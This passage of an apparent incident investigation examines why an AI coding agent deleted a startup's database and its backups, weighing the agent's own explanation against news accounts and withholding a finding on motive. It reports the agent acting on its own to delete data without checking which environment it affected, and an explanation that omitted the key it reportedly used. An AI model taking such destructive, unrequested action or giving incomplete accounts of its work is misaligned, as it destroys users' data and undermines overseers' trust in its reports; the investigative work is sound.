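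3. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had acted on its own to "fix" a mismatch in login details. It did not mention the key that Crane says it used. This is one answer from one session, and the investigator has not seen the conversation that led up to it.

4. The investigator has found no published test of the agent's explanation. She knows of no rerun with the login details corrected, and no repeated questioning in neutral words. The agent's account of the command agrees with Railway's, but this does not support its account of the motive.

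5. It remains unknown whether the agent believed that the database belonged to the test environment, whether it considered its rules before acting, and how often it would do the same again. Published accounts also disagree about its task. Crane describes routine work in the test environment, whereas TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that the company was using the agent on live systems. One news report mentions a clean-up instruction that Crane does not.

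6. The investigator therefore makes no finding about why the agent deleted the database. She would reconsider if she obtained the full transcript, including any reasoning the agent wrote before the command, or the results of enough reruns with one fact changed at a time. PocketOS does not need to wait for either before it replaces the key with one that cannot delete storage.
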